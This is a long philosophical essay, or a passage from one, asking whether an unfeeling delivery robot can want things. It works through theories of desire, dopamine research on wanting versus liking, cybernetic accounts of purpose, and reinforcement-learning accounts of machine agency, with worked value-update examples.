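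Seth's objection weakens Chalmers's argument but does not show that silicon could not support a mind. It also concerns consciousness, and the silicon Anna may not need to be conscious to want her chocolate.

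## What it is to want something

If the silicon Anna wants her chocolate, something about her must make that true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes what usually accompanies a desire for tea. Nora, who wants some, makes herself a cup or feels the urge to. She finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, keeps thinking about it, and judges that tea would be a good idea. In everyday life these effects occur together, so people rarely need to ask which of them her desire consists in. But the delivery robot shows only some of them, and whether it wants to deliver the parcel depends on which ones are essential to wanting.

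### A disposition to act

On the most widely held theory, only the actions matter. In the simplest version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. This implies that a woman who stutters wants to stutter, because she is disposed to. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and Michael Smith avoid this result by bringing in beliefs. For Stalnaker, Anna wants chocolate if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to get her some if her beliefs were true. If she thinks there is a bar in the cupboard, she goes to the cupboard, even if her flatmate ate the bar yesterday. The woman who stutters does nothing like this. For example, she doesn't seek out situations that she believes will make her stutter.

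The theory's main strength is that it shows how a desire and a belief together explain what someone does, as in Dietrich and List's example of the cat in the kitchen. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in their *Introduction* to a collection on desire, call the theory the main dogma of the subject because philosophers so often assume it without defending it in detail.

By this standard, the robot wants to deliver the parcel, provided its map and estimates count as beliefs. When a traffic report changes an estimate, the robot takes whichever road would be best if the new estimate were right. It makes no difference that programmers gave it the goal or that it presumably feels nothing.

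Dennis Stampe gives the counterexample of a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and whose belief makes her serve that way. She is disposed to do what she believes will produce a double fault, but she doesn't want one. Some philosophers reply that a desire is a state whose function is to produce actions, and that a belief about serving doesn't have the function of making people lose points. If designers can give a state a function, the robot meets this condition too, because its designers put the delivery score there to steer it.

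### Radio Man

A stranger example, from Warren Quinn in 1993, raises a deeper doubt. Quinn imagined being in a state that consists only of a disposition to try to turn on any radio he sees to be off, other things being equal. He doesn't do it to hear music, the news or anything else, and he sees nothing good in a radio's being on.

Philosophers now call this character Radio Man. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, point out that turning on radios isn't a reflex for him. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios inside, but will stay out if he believes someone has wired them to explosives. So he meets Stalnaker's definition.

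Quinn asked whether Radio Man's disposition gives him even a weak reason to turn on a radio when doing so has no downside. By a reason, he meant something that counts in favour of an action, not merely something that causes it. If Anna snaps at her flatmate because she is tired, her tiredness explains the outburst but doesn't count in favour of it. Quinn thought the same was true of Radio Man's disposition. It may help to cause what he does, but "it does not make the act sensible". To have a reason, he would need to think that turning on the radio leads to something good or away from something bad.

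Smithies and Weiss imagine Radio Man asking himself why he is doing this. He doesn't feel like listening to the radio and doesn't enjoy pressing the switch, and nobody else benefits. He knows about his disposition only because he has noticed what he keeps doing, which is no argument for doing it again. They add the general principle that people have a reason for an action only if it would be rational for them to conclude on reflection that they have one. The principle is controversial, but even without it Radio Man seems to be wasting his time.

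A defender of the action theory might reply that the disposition is too simple to be a desire. Suppose Radio Man becomes more resourceful. He learns the opening hours of electrical shops, saves up for train tickets to towns that have more of them, and gives up a holiday to go. He now pursues radios much as a collector pursues stamps, but he still can't say what the point is. Making the disposition more complex doesn't seem to help. But adding feelings would make a difference, such as excitement at the sight of a shop window or missing the radios when he was away.

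Functionalists have a better version of this reply. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls holistic theories, a state is a desire if it has enough of the effects of Nora's desire, none of which is essential. Radio Man's state has only one of these effects, so it is at best a borderline case. Functionalists can keep their theory this way, but they have to give up the claim that a disposition to act is enough for desire, and the case for saying that the robot wants anything rested on that claim.

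Alternatively, Radio Man may have a desire and merely lack a reason. Smith took this view in 2012, arguing that Radio Man has an urge to turn on radios and that this urge is a desire (quoted in the philosophy blog Atheist Ethicist, 2018). Quinn himself wrote that he was not at all sure whether the state was a desire. Smithies and Weiss deny that it is, because they think that giving reasons is part of what desires do. On their view, if Anna simply fancies a gin, that gives her some reason to order one.

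Not everyone agrees that desires give reasons. Donald Davidson described a man with a yen to drink a can of paint, who seems to have a desire but no reason to act on it. As Jonathan Dancy remarked, wanting to do something silly doesn't make it less silly. Smithies and Weiss answer that the man does have a reason, though the prospect of being sick easily outweighs it. Neither side has a decisive argument. But some of the appeal of Smith's reply comes from the word "urge", which suggests a push that a person can feel, and Quinn mentioned no such feeling. Even a felt push might not help, because someone can feel an irresistible urge to vomit without finding the idea attractive.

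So we can call Radio Man's state a desire without contradiction, but it gives him no way to justify what he does. The robot may want to deliver the parcel in the same thin sense. The blogger distrusts such examples because people invented the word "desire" for everyday circumstances and may learn little by applying it to strange ones. That warning is fair for Radio Man, who is imaginary, but it applies less to the robot, which engineers can build.

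### Seeing something as good

Quinn's diagnosis suggests another theory, on which Radio Man lacks a desire because he sees nothing good in what he does. The simplest version equates wanting something with believing that it is good, or that there is a reason for it. Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, argues against this with a story about a man who loves chocolate and is looking at a dry sponge cake with a lavish chocolate coating. A scientist alters him so that contact with the chocolate will hurt and cancel any pleasure. The man believes the scientist and no longer thinks there is any reason to eat the cake, but he still feels drawn to it. Shaw also mentions a child who wants ice cream before she can think about reasons.

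Graham Oddie holds that to want something is for it to seem good to you, and that how things seem can survive a change of belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Likewise, the cake can still seem good to a man who knows it isn't. Stampe, who holds a similar view, argues that a person can consistently say that exercise is good although it doesn't seem good to her at the moment, but that it would be much odder for her to say she wants something that doesn't seem good to her in any way.

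Animals are the hardest case for the view that wanting something involves its seeming good. A rat wants to get away from a cat, but rats seem to have neither a concept nor a perception of goodness. If rats can want things without either, it is unclear why people should need them. A defender of the view can reply that things appear good to a rat in some more primitive way, but then has to explain what that way is.

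The same difficulty makes it unclear what the theory implies about the robot. Suppose the main road scores 7 and the park 6. If an option appears good to a system whenever the system gives it a high number and tends to choose it, then the main road appears good to the robot. But Radio Man's brain could also contain a high number for radios that are on, and by hypothesis he sees nothing good in them. So the theory needs something besides the number. Daniel Friedrich, whose view Lauria and Deonna describe, suggests that it is a feeling, so that someone who wants a cup of coffee represents having it as good by feeling a need for it.

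### Attraction and pleasure

Smithies and Weiss also think that Radio Man lacks affect. On their theory, to want something for its own sake is to feel attracted to the prospect, or averse to going without it, or at least to be disposed to feel that way. Someone who hates tomatoes can avoid them at a salad bar while absorbed in a conversation. She feels nothing about tomatoes then, but she would if she thought about eating one. Wanting something only as a means doesn't require any such feeling or disposition toward it. A man with sore joints may take cod liver oil simply because he wants the pain to stop and believes the oil will help.

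Smithies later replaced attraction with pleasure in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*. In this version, a person wants something if she is disposed to take pleasure in what she imagines when she imagines it happening, or displeasure when she imagines it not happening. Smithies bases the theory on imagining because of cases like that of Charlotte, who would like to watch a rare sport again, but only while she doesn't know whether she ever will. If she learned that a match was on, she would lose interest, so she isn't disposed to enjoy the news, though she does enjoy the thought of watching. The theory can also make sense of unrequited love, which hurts even though it is pleasant to imagine the other person returning it.

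Radio Man takes no pleasure in the thought of a radio being on, so Smithies concludes that he doesn't want it on. Smithies also argues that his theory explains how people know what they want. If a friend offers Anna another glass of wine, she can find out whether she wants it by imagining drinking it and noticing how the thought feels. Unlike Radio Man, she doesn't have to watch her own behaviour.

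The theory has more trouble with things people do without any pleasant thoughts. Fred Feldman imagined Bob, who has to walk a long way in the hot sun to buy beer. Smithies replies that Bob may be pleased with the walk as a means to the beer. If he isn't, Smithies says, he doesn't want to walk and does it only because he wants the beer. This fits how people talk. Feldman's other example, which is harder for the theory, is someone who does her duty for its own sake and takes no pleasure in it, or even in the thought of it. Smithies accepts that she has no desire to do it, and says she acts because she believes it is right.

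If Smithies is right, the robot wants nothing, because it has no disposition to feel pleasure. But the dutiful person can decide what to do and stick to it without a desire in Smithies's sense. So even if the robot has no desires, it might still be able to decide and stick to its decision, which is part of having a will.

His theory also poses a problem for functionalists. Many philosophers who doubt that a feeling can be defined by its causes and effects still hope to define desire that way. If wanting something is being disposed to feel pleasure in it, nobody can fully explain desire in functional terms without also explaining pleasure in those terms.

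### The Weather Watchers

Radio Man acts without feeling anything. In 1994 Galen Strawson described the opposite case, the Weather Watchers, who are intelligent creatures rooted to the surface of their planet and fascinated by the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, and they want things, such as sunshine. But they are physically incapable of any behaviour, and are not even disposed to it. If this description makes sense, a creature can want something without being disposed to bring it about.

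An obvious reply is that the Weather Watchers would do something about the weather if they could. In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan objects to conditions this broad. Almost anyone would bring about what she wants if nothing prevented her, so every desire would automatically come with such a disposition, and mentioning it wouldn't explain what the desire is.

A couple can want good weather for their wedding even though they can't do anything about it, and it would be perverse to deny this. So the Weather Watchers' inability to affect the weather doesn't show that they only wish for sunshine, as someone might wish never to have been born.

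A functionalist who accepts the holistic theory can agree with Strawson that the Weather Watchers have desires. Those desires still interact with their other states, since a black cloud disappoints them and they keep thinking about tomorrow. The example therefore counts against the action theory but doesn't show that wanting consists in feeling. To show that, Strawson would have to remove the pleasure and disappointment, leave all their other inner workings in place, and convince the functionalist that no desire remained.

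### Reward learning

In a 2004 book, Timothy Schroeder treats desire as a natural kind, like water, whose nature may differ from the features by which people recognise it. He argues that desire's effects on action, pleasure and attention have a common cause, the brain system that releases the chemical messenger dopamine. The output of this system drives reward-based learning, in which an outcome strengthens whatever led to it. If finding chocolate in the cupboard makes Anna more likely to look there again, the chocolate has acted as a reward. For Schroeder, to want something is to use representations of it to drive this kind of learning.

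Schroeder's theory explains how a desire can stay equally strong while its effects vary. A father may do less for his daughter when he is sleepy or in low spirits, but he wants her to do well just as much. If wanting is only a disposition to act or to feel, it is hard to avoid saying that his desire has weakened. Schroeder can say that the desire is just as strong but has less influence at the moment.

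Other consequences of this theory are strange. A creature like a Weather Watcher, but without emotions, could want sunny days without feeling good about them, feeling bad about clouds or being inclined to do anything. The theory also implies that the robot, if its program is fixed, doesn't want to deliver the parcel, however persistently it tries, whereas the action theory implies that it does. The robot would want to deliver parcels if it could represent a delivery and engineers used the standard equations for reward learning to let each delivery strengthen the routines that led to it.

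Carolyn Morillo drew a different conclusion from the same brain system. She identified dopamine release with pleasure, which would mean that desires are episodes of pleasure. Experimenters could test her claim.

### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues thought so too, until their experiments on rats changed their minds. They judged how much a rat liked a taste by its immediate reactions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, and gape and shake their heads at bitter ones.

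In 1998 Berridge and Terry Robinson reported destroying up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if nobody had fed them. But they still licked their lips, as other rats do, when the experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths.

According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it, but changes in dopamine do not reliably alter the signs of liking. Smithies mentions that rats with raised dopamine may even eat food they appear to find disgusting.

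People show a similar split between wanting and liking. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reports that drugs blocking dopamine receptors reduced how much people wanted more food, cocaine or heroin, but not how much they said they liked them. Its author regards such splits as exceptions, often caused by artificial interference with the dopamine system.

The best-known application is to addiction. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated use makes the dopamine system overreact to a drug and to anything associated with it, so an addict can want the drug more and more without liking it any better. If dopamine were pleasure, this sensitivity would make addicts enjoy each dose more, and they could make do with less. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points out that nobody thinks addiction works like that.

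These results count heavily against Morillo's claim that dopamine release is pleasure. They are also a problem for the view that wanting something is being disposed to enjoy it when you get it. They bear less directly on Smithies's view, which concerns pleasure in the thought of getting something. A rat's face shows how it reacts to food in its mouth, but not how it feels about food it hasn't reached. Perhaps the rats with raised dopamine looked forward to the food and were then disgusted by it. Smithies thinks it more likely that the prospect gave them no pleasure, in which case they resemble Radio Man and don't really want the food.

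Berridge and Robinson use "wanting", in quotation marks, for the pull of a reward or of a cue for it. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes a passage saying that this pull "need not have a conscious goal". Ordinary wanting, such as wanting to learn French, has a goal that the person can state. A split between this pull and liking therefore need not be a split between desire and pleasure.

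Still, Smithies's view oddly implies that a smoker who is desperate for a cigarette doesn't really want it if her craving is painful and even the thought of smoking gives her no pleasure. The earlier theory of Smithies and Weiss handles this case better, because they hold that attraction need not be pleasant and mention bodily cravings as an example. Defenders of affect would do better to require attraction instead of pleasure.

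The starving rats also pose a problem for affect theories. On these theories, if the rats still felt attracted to the thought of sugar, they wanted food even though they made no effort to get it. It seems more natural to say that they had stopped wanting it, as the action theory implies. But nobody knows what the rats felt between meals, so the affect theorist can agree that they had stopped wanting food and add that they no longer felt the attraction either.

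Berridge and Robinson found that the same rats could still learn to dislike a taste that had made them ill. This doesn't refute Schroeder, because learning about a taste may differ from learning which actions lead to reward. But it does make the dopamine system look less like the single source of everything to do with reward.

### Why a hungry rat may not work for food

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied how an animal's needs affect its goals. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes one of their experiments, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned food pellets and the other a sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty, which made the solution more useful to them. The rats performed the action that had earned the solution more often only if they had previously been given the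 solution while thirsty.

*Animal emotion* reports a similar experiment by Balleine from 1992. Rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for a food they had never eaten. Balleine then withheld food from some of them and tested how much each group pressed when the lever no longer produced anything, so that they couldn't learn from new rewards. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. Rats that had earlier eaten the food while hungry did adjust their pressing to its new value. Similarly, rats that learn to press while hungry don't immediately press less once they are full.

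Hunger alone doesn't make a rat value a particular food as a goal. The rat has to find out how good the food is when it is hungry. Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, uses experiments that show this to distinguish desires from basic drives like hunger, because the two influence action in different ways. He presents this as an advantage over Schroeder's theory, which separates the two less sharply.

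Dickinson and Balleine explained the results by proposing that a hungry rat enjoys the food more, and that this experience raises the food's value as a goal. If they are right, feeling connects the body's needs to the goals an animal pursues. Similarly, Anna might learn on a mountain hike how good a plain cheese sandwich tastes when she is hungry, and pack one the next time.

But the rat has no food to enjoy during the test, so it relies on a value that it learned earlier and remembers. Pleasure may have caused its desire without being part of it, just as a holiday in Kyoto can cause a desire to learn Japanese. The experiments also measured lever presses, not feelings. Engineers could give the delivery robot a value for its charging station that rises only after it has used the station with a low battery. The robot would then show the same pattern, presumably without feeling pleasure.

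Some motivation can change without new experience. In 2013 Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, trained rats to expect a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth when a certain lever appeared, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt for the first time in their lives. The rats went straight to the lever and nibbled it, although they had only ever found the water disgusting. A bodily need can immediately change how attractive a cue is, while the value of a goal changes only with experience. The ordinary word "want" covers both processes, but a theory that fits one may not fit the other.

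### Valence in human decisions

In *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarizes part of his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, Carruthers argues that valence (pleasure or displeasure) plays a role in nearly all human decisions. When someone considers an option, she imagines carrying it out. Networks in her brain respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of how she represents it. Carruthers holds that the desire is this representation with pleasure built in.

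He distinguishes such desires from goals, and thinks that many philosophers confuse the two. Anna may have the goal of finishing her tax return by Friday, and this goal can shape her week even if the thought of tax never appeals to her. If she has to decide on Wednesday whether to work on the return or go swimming, valence affects her decision, because the prospect of being done with it pleases her and the prospect of a fine does not.

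Like Smithies, Carruthers explains desire in terms of pleasure, and he argues against explaining pleasure in terms of desire. People often enjoy having finished an unpleasant job, but they rarely want the job to continue and don't want to start another, so their enjoyment can't be a desire for more of the same.

Unlike Smithies, Carruthers holds that pleasure can be unconscious. When the gut detects sugar or fat, it sends signals to parts of the brain below the cortex, and he counts these signals as pleasure although the person doesn't notice them. On his account, pleasure carries information about what is good for an animal in evolutionary terms, and it guides decisions and learning. This information can be wrong. A taste for sugar that helped people when food was scarce can mislead them in a supermarket.

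Carruthers holds that pleasure and displeasure supply the values that go into a cost-benefit calculation. If he is right, feeling and calculation are much less distinct than critics of the cost-benefit account often suggest when they say that calculation leaves feeling out. He also thinks desire includes an automatic urge to act, which leads to movement unless something inhibits it. Radio Man could have this urge without any pleasure or displeasure, which would explain why he seems both to want something and not to want it.

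It is less clear whether the robot's scores could count as valence. Like valence, they attach to predicted outcomes and are used to compare them. But nothing has adaptive value for the robot the way sugar does for an animal, because the robot doesn't reproduce and natural selection didn't shape its scores. This may not matter to someone who cares only about the role valence plays in decisions.

### Is feeling part of wanting?

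Functionalists can regard feeling as how animals want things, not as part of what wanting is. Animals use feeling to value outcomes, to connect those values with their needs, and to choose between options. On this view, a machine that did all this by other means would want things too, just as a quartz watch keeps time without a grandfather clock's pendulum.

Smithies and Weiss would reject the comparison. A pendulum matters only for what it does, but the Radio Man example is meant to show that feeling matters for more than what it does. Radio Man's state moves him towards radios, but he sees no reason to go. If his brain assigned a value to radios, adjusted it to his needs and compared it with other values, all without any feeling, they would say he still had no reason to go and no desire to. Unconscious valence of the kind Carruthers describes would not be enough for them, because Radio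 Man couldn't find it on reflection.

Experiments on animals can't easily decide between these views. The rats probably have feelings as well as the states that guide their behaviour, and when one occurs without the other, each side can describe the result in its own terms. If a rat pursues food without feeling attracted to it, Smithies says that the rat doesn't want the food, and a defender of the action theory says that it does.

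The evidence makes it likely that valence plays a large part in how people and rats come to want things. The argument that valence must be felt depends much more on Radio Man and on the claim that a desire always gives its owner a reason. Someone could reject that claim by holding that the man with the can of paint has a desire to drink it but no reason to. They would then have little reason to deny that an unfeeling robot could want to deliver its parcel.

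## Where a system's goals come from

Even if an unfeeling robot can want to deliver its parcel, a critic can say that the goal belongs to the engineers who chose it. The critic could mean that the robot has no goal and only serves its makers' purposes, as a hammer does, or that it pursues a goal only because someone else decided that it should.

### Purpose as error correction

The comparison with a hammer is less convincing for a torpedo that steers towards its target. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) used such a torpedo as an example of a machine with a purpose of its own. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces their paper to wartime work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who were trying to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they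 looked for one account of purpose that would cover both animals and machines.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else, as when a homing torpedo hits a ship. A clock's behaviour isn't purposeful in this sense, because the clock runs in an orderly way but isn't heading for any final condition. The torpedo's behaviour is purposeful because it uses signals from the ship to reduce its own error, which engineers call negative feedback.

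The delivery robot could steer in this way. Suppose it measures how far it is off course and corrects a fixed share, k, of the error each second:

new error = error − k × error

If the robot starts 10 degrees off course and k is 0.5, its error falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, then 1.25. If k is 2.5, the robot overshoots by more each time, and its error goes to −15 degrees, then 22.5, then −33.75. Rosenblueth and his colleagues noticed that some patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, move like this. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings wider and wider as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

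In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor argued that their definitions were too broad. They defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, so a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. That definition is easy to repair. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The torpedo reaches the ship and is also destroyed, and one might think that only someone who knows what torpedoes are for could tell which of these is the goal. Feedback partly answers this doubt, because the torpedo corrects its course when it drifts away from the ship but makes no correction when it is likely to remain intact.

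In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a harder case, a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. The cat is after a mouse, but there is no mouse to send it signals. Explaining this requires something inside the cat that stands for a mouse, but the 1943 definition deliberately ignored what goes on inside.

Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* in reply to Taylor's objections to their paper. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a human being or a set of mechanical controls was steering. The man has to dodge the car either way, but the person who wants him dead may be the driver in one case and whoever built the controls in the other.

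Later philosophers tried to define goals by how persistently a system returns to some state. But a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from any side, however often someone pushes it away, and nobody thinks it has a goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau goes through several attempts to exclude such cases. One required at least two independent forces that restore the state. Mammals meet this requirement when they keep their blood at about 90 per cent water, since the kidneys take water out and the muscles release it. But a steel pendulum with a magnet underneath also meets it, through gravity and magnetism, and adding a magnet doesn't give a pendulum a goal. Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to leave out value.

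The marble is weaker evidence against the original proposal. Rosenblueth and his colleagues counted only active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, as purposeful, and the marble's energy comes from whoever pushed it. But an ordinary heating system with a thermostat passes their test. If error correction is enough for a purpose, even very simple machines have purposes, and having one is only a small step towards having a will.

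### Whether anything comes out that nobody put in

The engineers of a heating system choose both its goal and its method, but some machines find their own methods. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that could learn within hours to play checkers better than he did. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and rejected the popular claim that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it.

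Samuel disagreed, although his own program looked like a good example. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives part of the reply he published in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as the machine's.

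The two men were partly talking about different things. Samuel's program found moves that he would have missed, which supports Wiener, but Samuel had decided what counted as winning. The delivery robot might likewise find a short cut its engineers didn't know about, but it would take the short cut only because they had told it to deliver parcels.

Samuel's argument shows where the machine's goals came from, but it doesn't follow that the machine lacks them. A girl who supports her father's football team got her loyalty from him, and she is just as disappointed as he is when the team loses. There are also alternatives to Samuel's view besides magic and illusion. Many philosophers think that people really do have wills, and that their wills arise from physical processes that obey laws as strictly as a machine does.

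Robin Hill argues in Communications of the ACM that a Turing machine contains no source of goals. She defines a volition as whatever yields a goal. If it is an internal state of the machine, a rule, or a symbol on the tape, she asks what put it there. A random change to a symbol would be new, but volition is supposed to be deliberate. If a volition is a process of running the program, it is not part of the Turing machine, which on her view only defines actions and does not perform them. She also refuses to call it an emergent property, because she thinks people project such properties onto machines.

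Hill's search for a part that starts goals from nothing would fail in a brain too, because Anna's wish for chocolate comes from hunger, habit or an advertisement, none of which is a volition. Her argument is therefore a good reason to stop looking for such a part, and it applies equally to brains and computers. But it leaves open whether some ways of acquiring a goal make the goal a system's own.

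### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the best-developed way for a machine to acquire aims that nobody wrote into it. The learner acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to get more reward over time. Because a reward may arrive long after the actions that led to it, the learner has to work out which actions those were.

In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas uses the example of making coffee to separate reward from value. Drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans is not, but it has a high value because it leads to the coffee. The value of a situation, or state, is the total reward the learner can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less.

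A common method, temporal-difference learning, improves each estimate of value by comparing it with the next one. In Haas's example, which comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, then lowers the figure to 60 per cent on Tuesday. Monday's figure already looks too high, so the forecaster can learn something before Saturday.

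When the learner moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is its old estimate of the value of s, and V(s′) is its estimate for the new state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things have gone better than expected. The learner then changes its old estimate by a fraction α of the error:

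V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose the delivery robot always goes from the depot to a bridge and then to the house, where it receives a reward of 10 and the trip ends. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. On the first trip, its estimates don't change until it delivers the parcel. The error is then 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the bridge's estimated value rises to 5.

On the second trip, the robot updates the depot's value as soon as it reaches the bridge. It has received no reward yet, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, which raises the depot's value to 2.25. The delivery then produces an error of 10 − 5 = 5, which raises the bridge's value to 7.5. After many trips, value has spread backwards from the delivery, making the bridge worth 10 and the depot 9. The errors disappear because the robot's predictions match what happens.

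To choose between actions, the robot can store a value Q for each action in each state and update it in nearly the same way. Suppose turning left at the depot earns 1 point immediately but leads to a dead end, while turning right earns nothing but leads to the bridge. A robot that counted only the next reward would turn left. After enough trips, this robot's Q for turning right is 9, so it turns right. In 2015 researchers combined this method with a large neural network and reached human-level scores on many Atari video games. The network received only the screen image and the changes in the score.

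Something similar seems to happen in animals. In the 1990s researchers found that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows the prediction error, which is partly why Schroeder could base a theory of desire on reward learning.

Reaching the bridge is now one of the robot's goals, although no engineer mentioned bridges. This answers part of Hill's question, because the robot acquired the goal by interacting with the world. But Samuel would call it a subsidiary intention, since the robot would stop pursuing the bridge if the engineers stopped rewarding deliveries. Haas points out that the reward in such systems is simply the researcher's way of telling the machine what to achieve.

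### Making meaning a cause

When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of the word she is singing plays no part. The philosopher Fred Dretske used this example in explaining how a thought could cause behaviour through its meaning as well as its physical properties. He argued that learning gives a thought's meaning a role in causing behaviour.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. At first this state has no connection with pecking. But the bird pecks at all sorts of things while exploring, and red pellets taste good, so its brain comes to link the state with pecking. If the state had occurred in front of gravel instead, pecking would have gone unrewarded and the link would not have formed. The fact that the state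 indicates red pellets therefore helps explain why it now makes the bird peck. For Dretske, this is enough to say that the bird acts because it thinks there are red pellets in front of it.

A thermostat also has an internal state that indicates cold and switches on the heating. But it is wired that way because an engineer knew of that connection, not because the thermostat learned it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked why this should matter if evolution or design can produce the same arrangement as learning. One could reply that thermostats would otherwise count as agents, as would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds that reply unsatisfying because it only restates the verdict Dretske wants. He adds that a learner is partly independent of what its designers knew. A robot that learns that the main road is blocked on market days is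 using a fact its engineers may not have known.

Butlin's main objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Its trainers showed it pictures, compared its answers with the correct labels and adjusted its connections. Patterns of activity that correlated with pictures of pandas came to cause the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore learned in the way Dretske requires, but it is hard to see what goal it could be pursuing.

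### Which learners are agents

According to Butlin, AlexNet is not sensitive to what its outputs lead to. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training never rewards an answer for making a later success possible. In reinforcement learning, each action affects the learner's next situation, and the learning method uses this. For example, the robot turns right at the depot because that gets it to the bridge.

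Butlin defines an agent as a system that has learned to respond selectively to its inputs. The learning process must promote some kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions, and it must be influenced by how the system's outputs change its later inputs. He intends this as an account of minimal agency, which doesn't require emotions, plans shared with others, or reflection on one's motives.

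The definition excludes the delivery robot as the engineers first built it. That robot had several of the capacities on Chai and Railton's list, but it calculated with numbers its programmers had typed in. Butlin holds that a system that only plans with a map it was given is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. The robot gradually becomes an agent as it learns its routes from reward, and it remains one if the engineers later switch the learning off.

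A system's past can therefore determine whether it is an agent. Suppose engineers record everything the trained robot does and use the records to train a second robot to produce the same action in each situation, as AlexNet was trained to produce labels. The second robot also turns right at the depot. But it was rewarded for matching the records, and would have been rewarded just as much for copying a robot that drove into the river. Butlin says this mimic is not an agent, because the usefulness of turning right explains the records but played no part in the mimic's own learning.

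Butlin connects goals with biological function. On a widely held theory, the heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that pumped blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, and a heart that fails to pump blood is malfunctioning. Butlin thinks learning can create standards of success in a similar way. The heart has a function without being an agent, but reinforcement learning shapes the activity of a whole system, so it can give the system a goal.

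### Looking ahead

The learner that stores a value for each action doesn't represent what will happen next. If the bridge closes, the robot has to go there and fail to cross before it lowers its estimates. With the values from the second trip, one failure cuts the value of the bridge from 7.5 to 3.75, and the robot may make several more trips before it tries another way.

Another kind of learner builds a model of its surroundings. It records where each action leads and which states bring a reward, then searches through possible sequences of actions and starts on the best one. If it learns that the bridge has closed, it changes one entry in its model, searches again and sets off towards the ford. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that such systems can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons, and that reinforcement learners in general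 meet plausible conditions for minimal agency.

In a natural sense, the robot now has a reason to go to the ford, because the ford leads to the house. Yet Radio Man can also plan, and he still sees no point in turning on the radios. Planning gives a system reasons for the steps it takes toward a goal, but Quinn was asking what reason it has to pursue the goal at all.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that the essence of agency, whether natural or artificial, is the ability to model the outcomes one's actions would have. This would apparently divide machines differently from Butlin's definition. A robot that plans with an engineer's map would seem to qualify even if it had learned nothing, while the simple learner, which stores values but predicts no outcomes, would seem not to. An advantage of the proposal is that we can tell whether a system is an agent by examining its present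 state. But it does not explain why one outcome should matter to the system more than another.

### Something to lose

A bacterium swims towards sugar because it needs sugar to stay alive. Its body is constantly breaking down, and it has to take in material to rebuild itself. The biologist Francisco Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson, who belong to a school called enactivism, held that purposes come from this need. In their view, sugar is just a molecule until an organism depends on it, and then it is food for that organism, which is better off with more of it than less.

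The delivery robot's metal and plastic will last just as long if it never delivers another parcel. A score of 10 is good only because of a rule that engineers wrote, and they could make it bad by reversing the sign in that rule.

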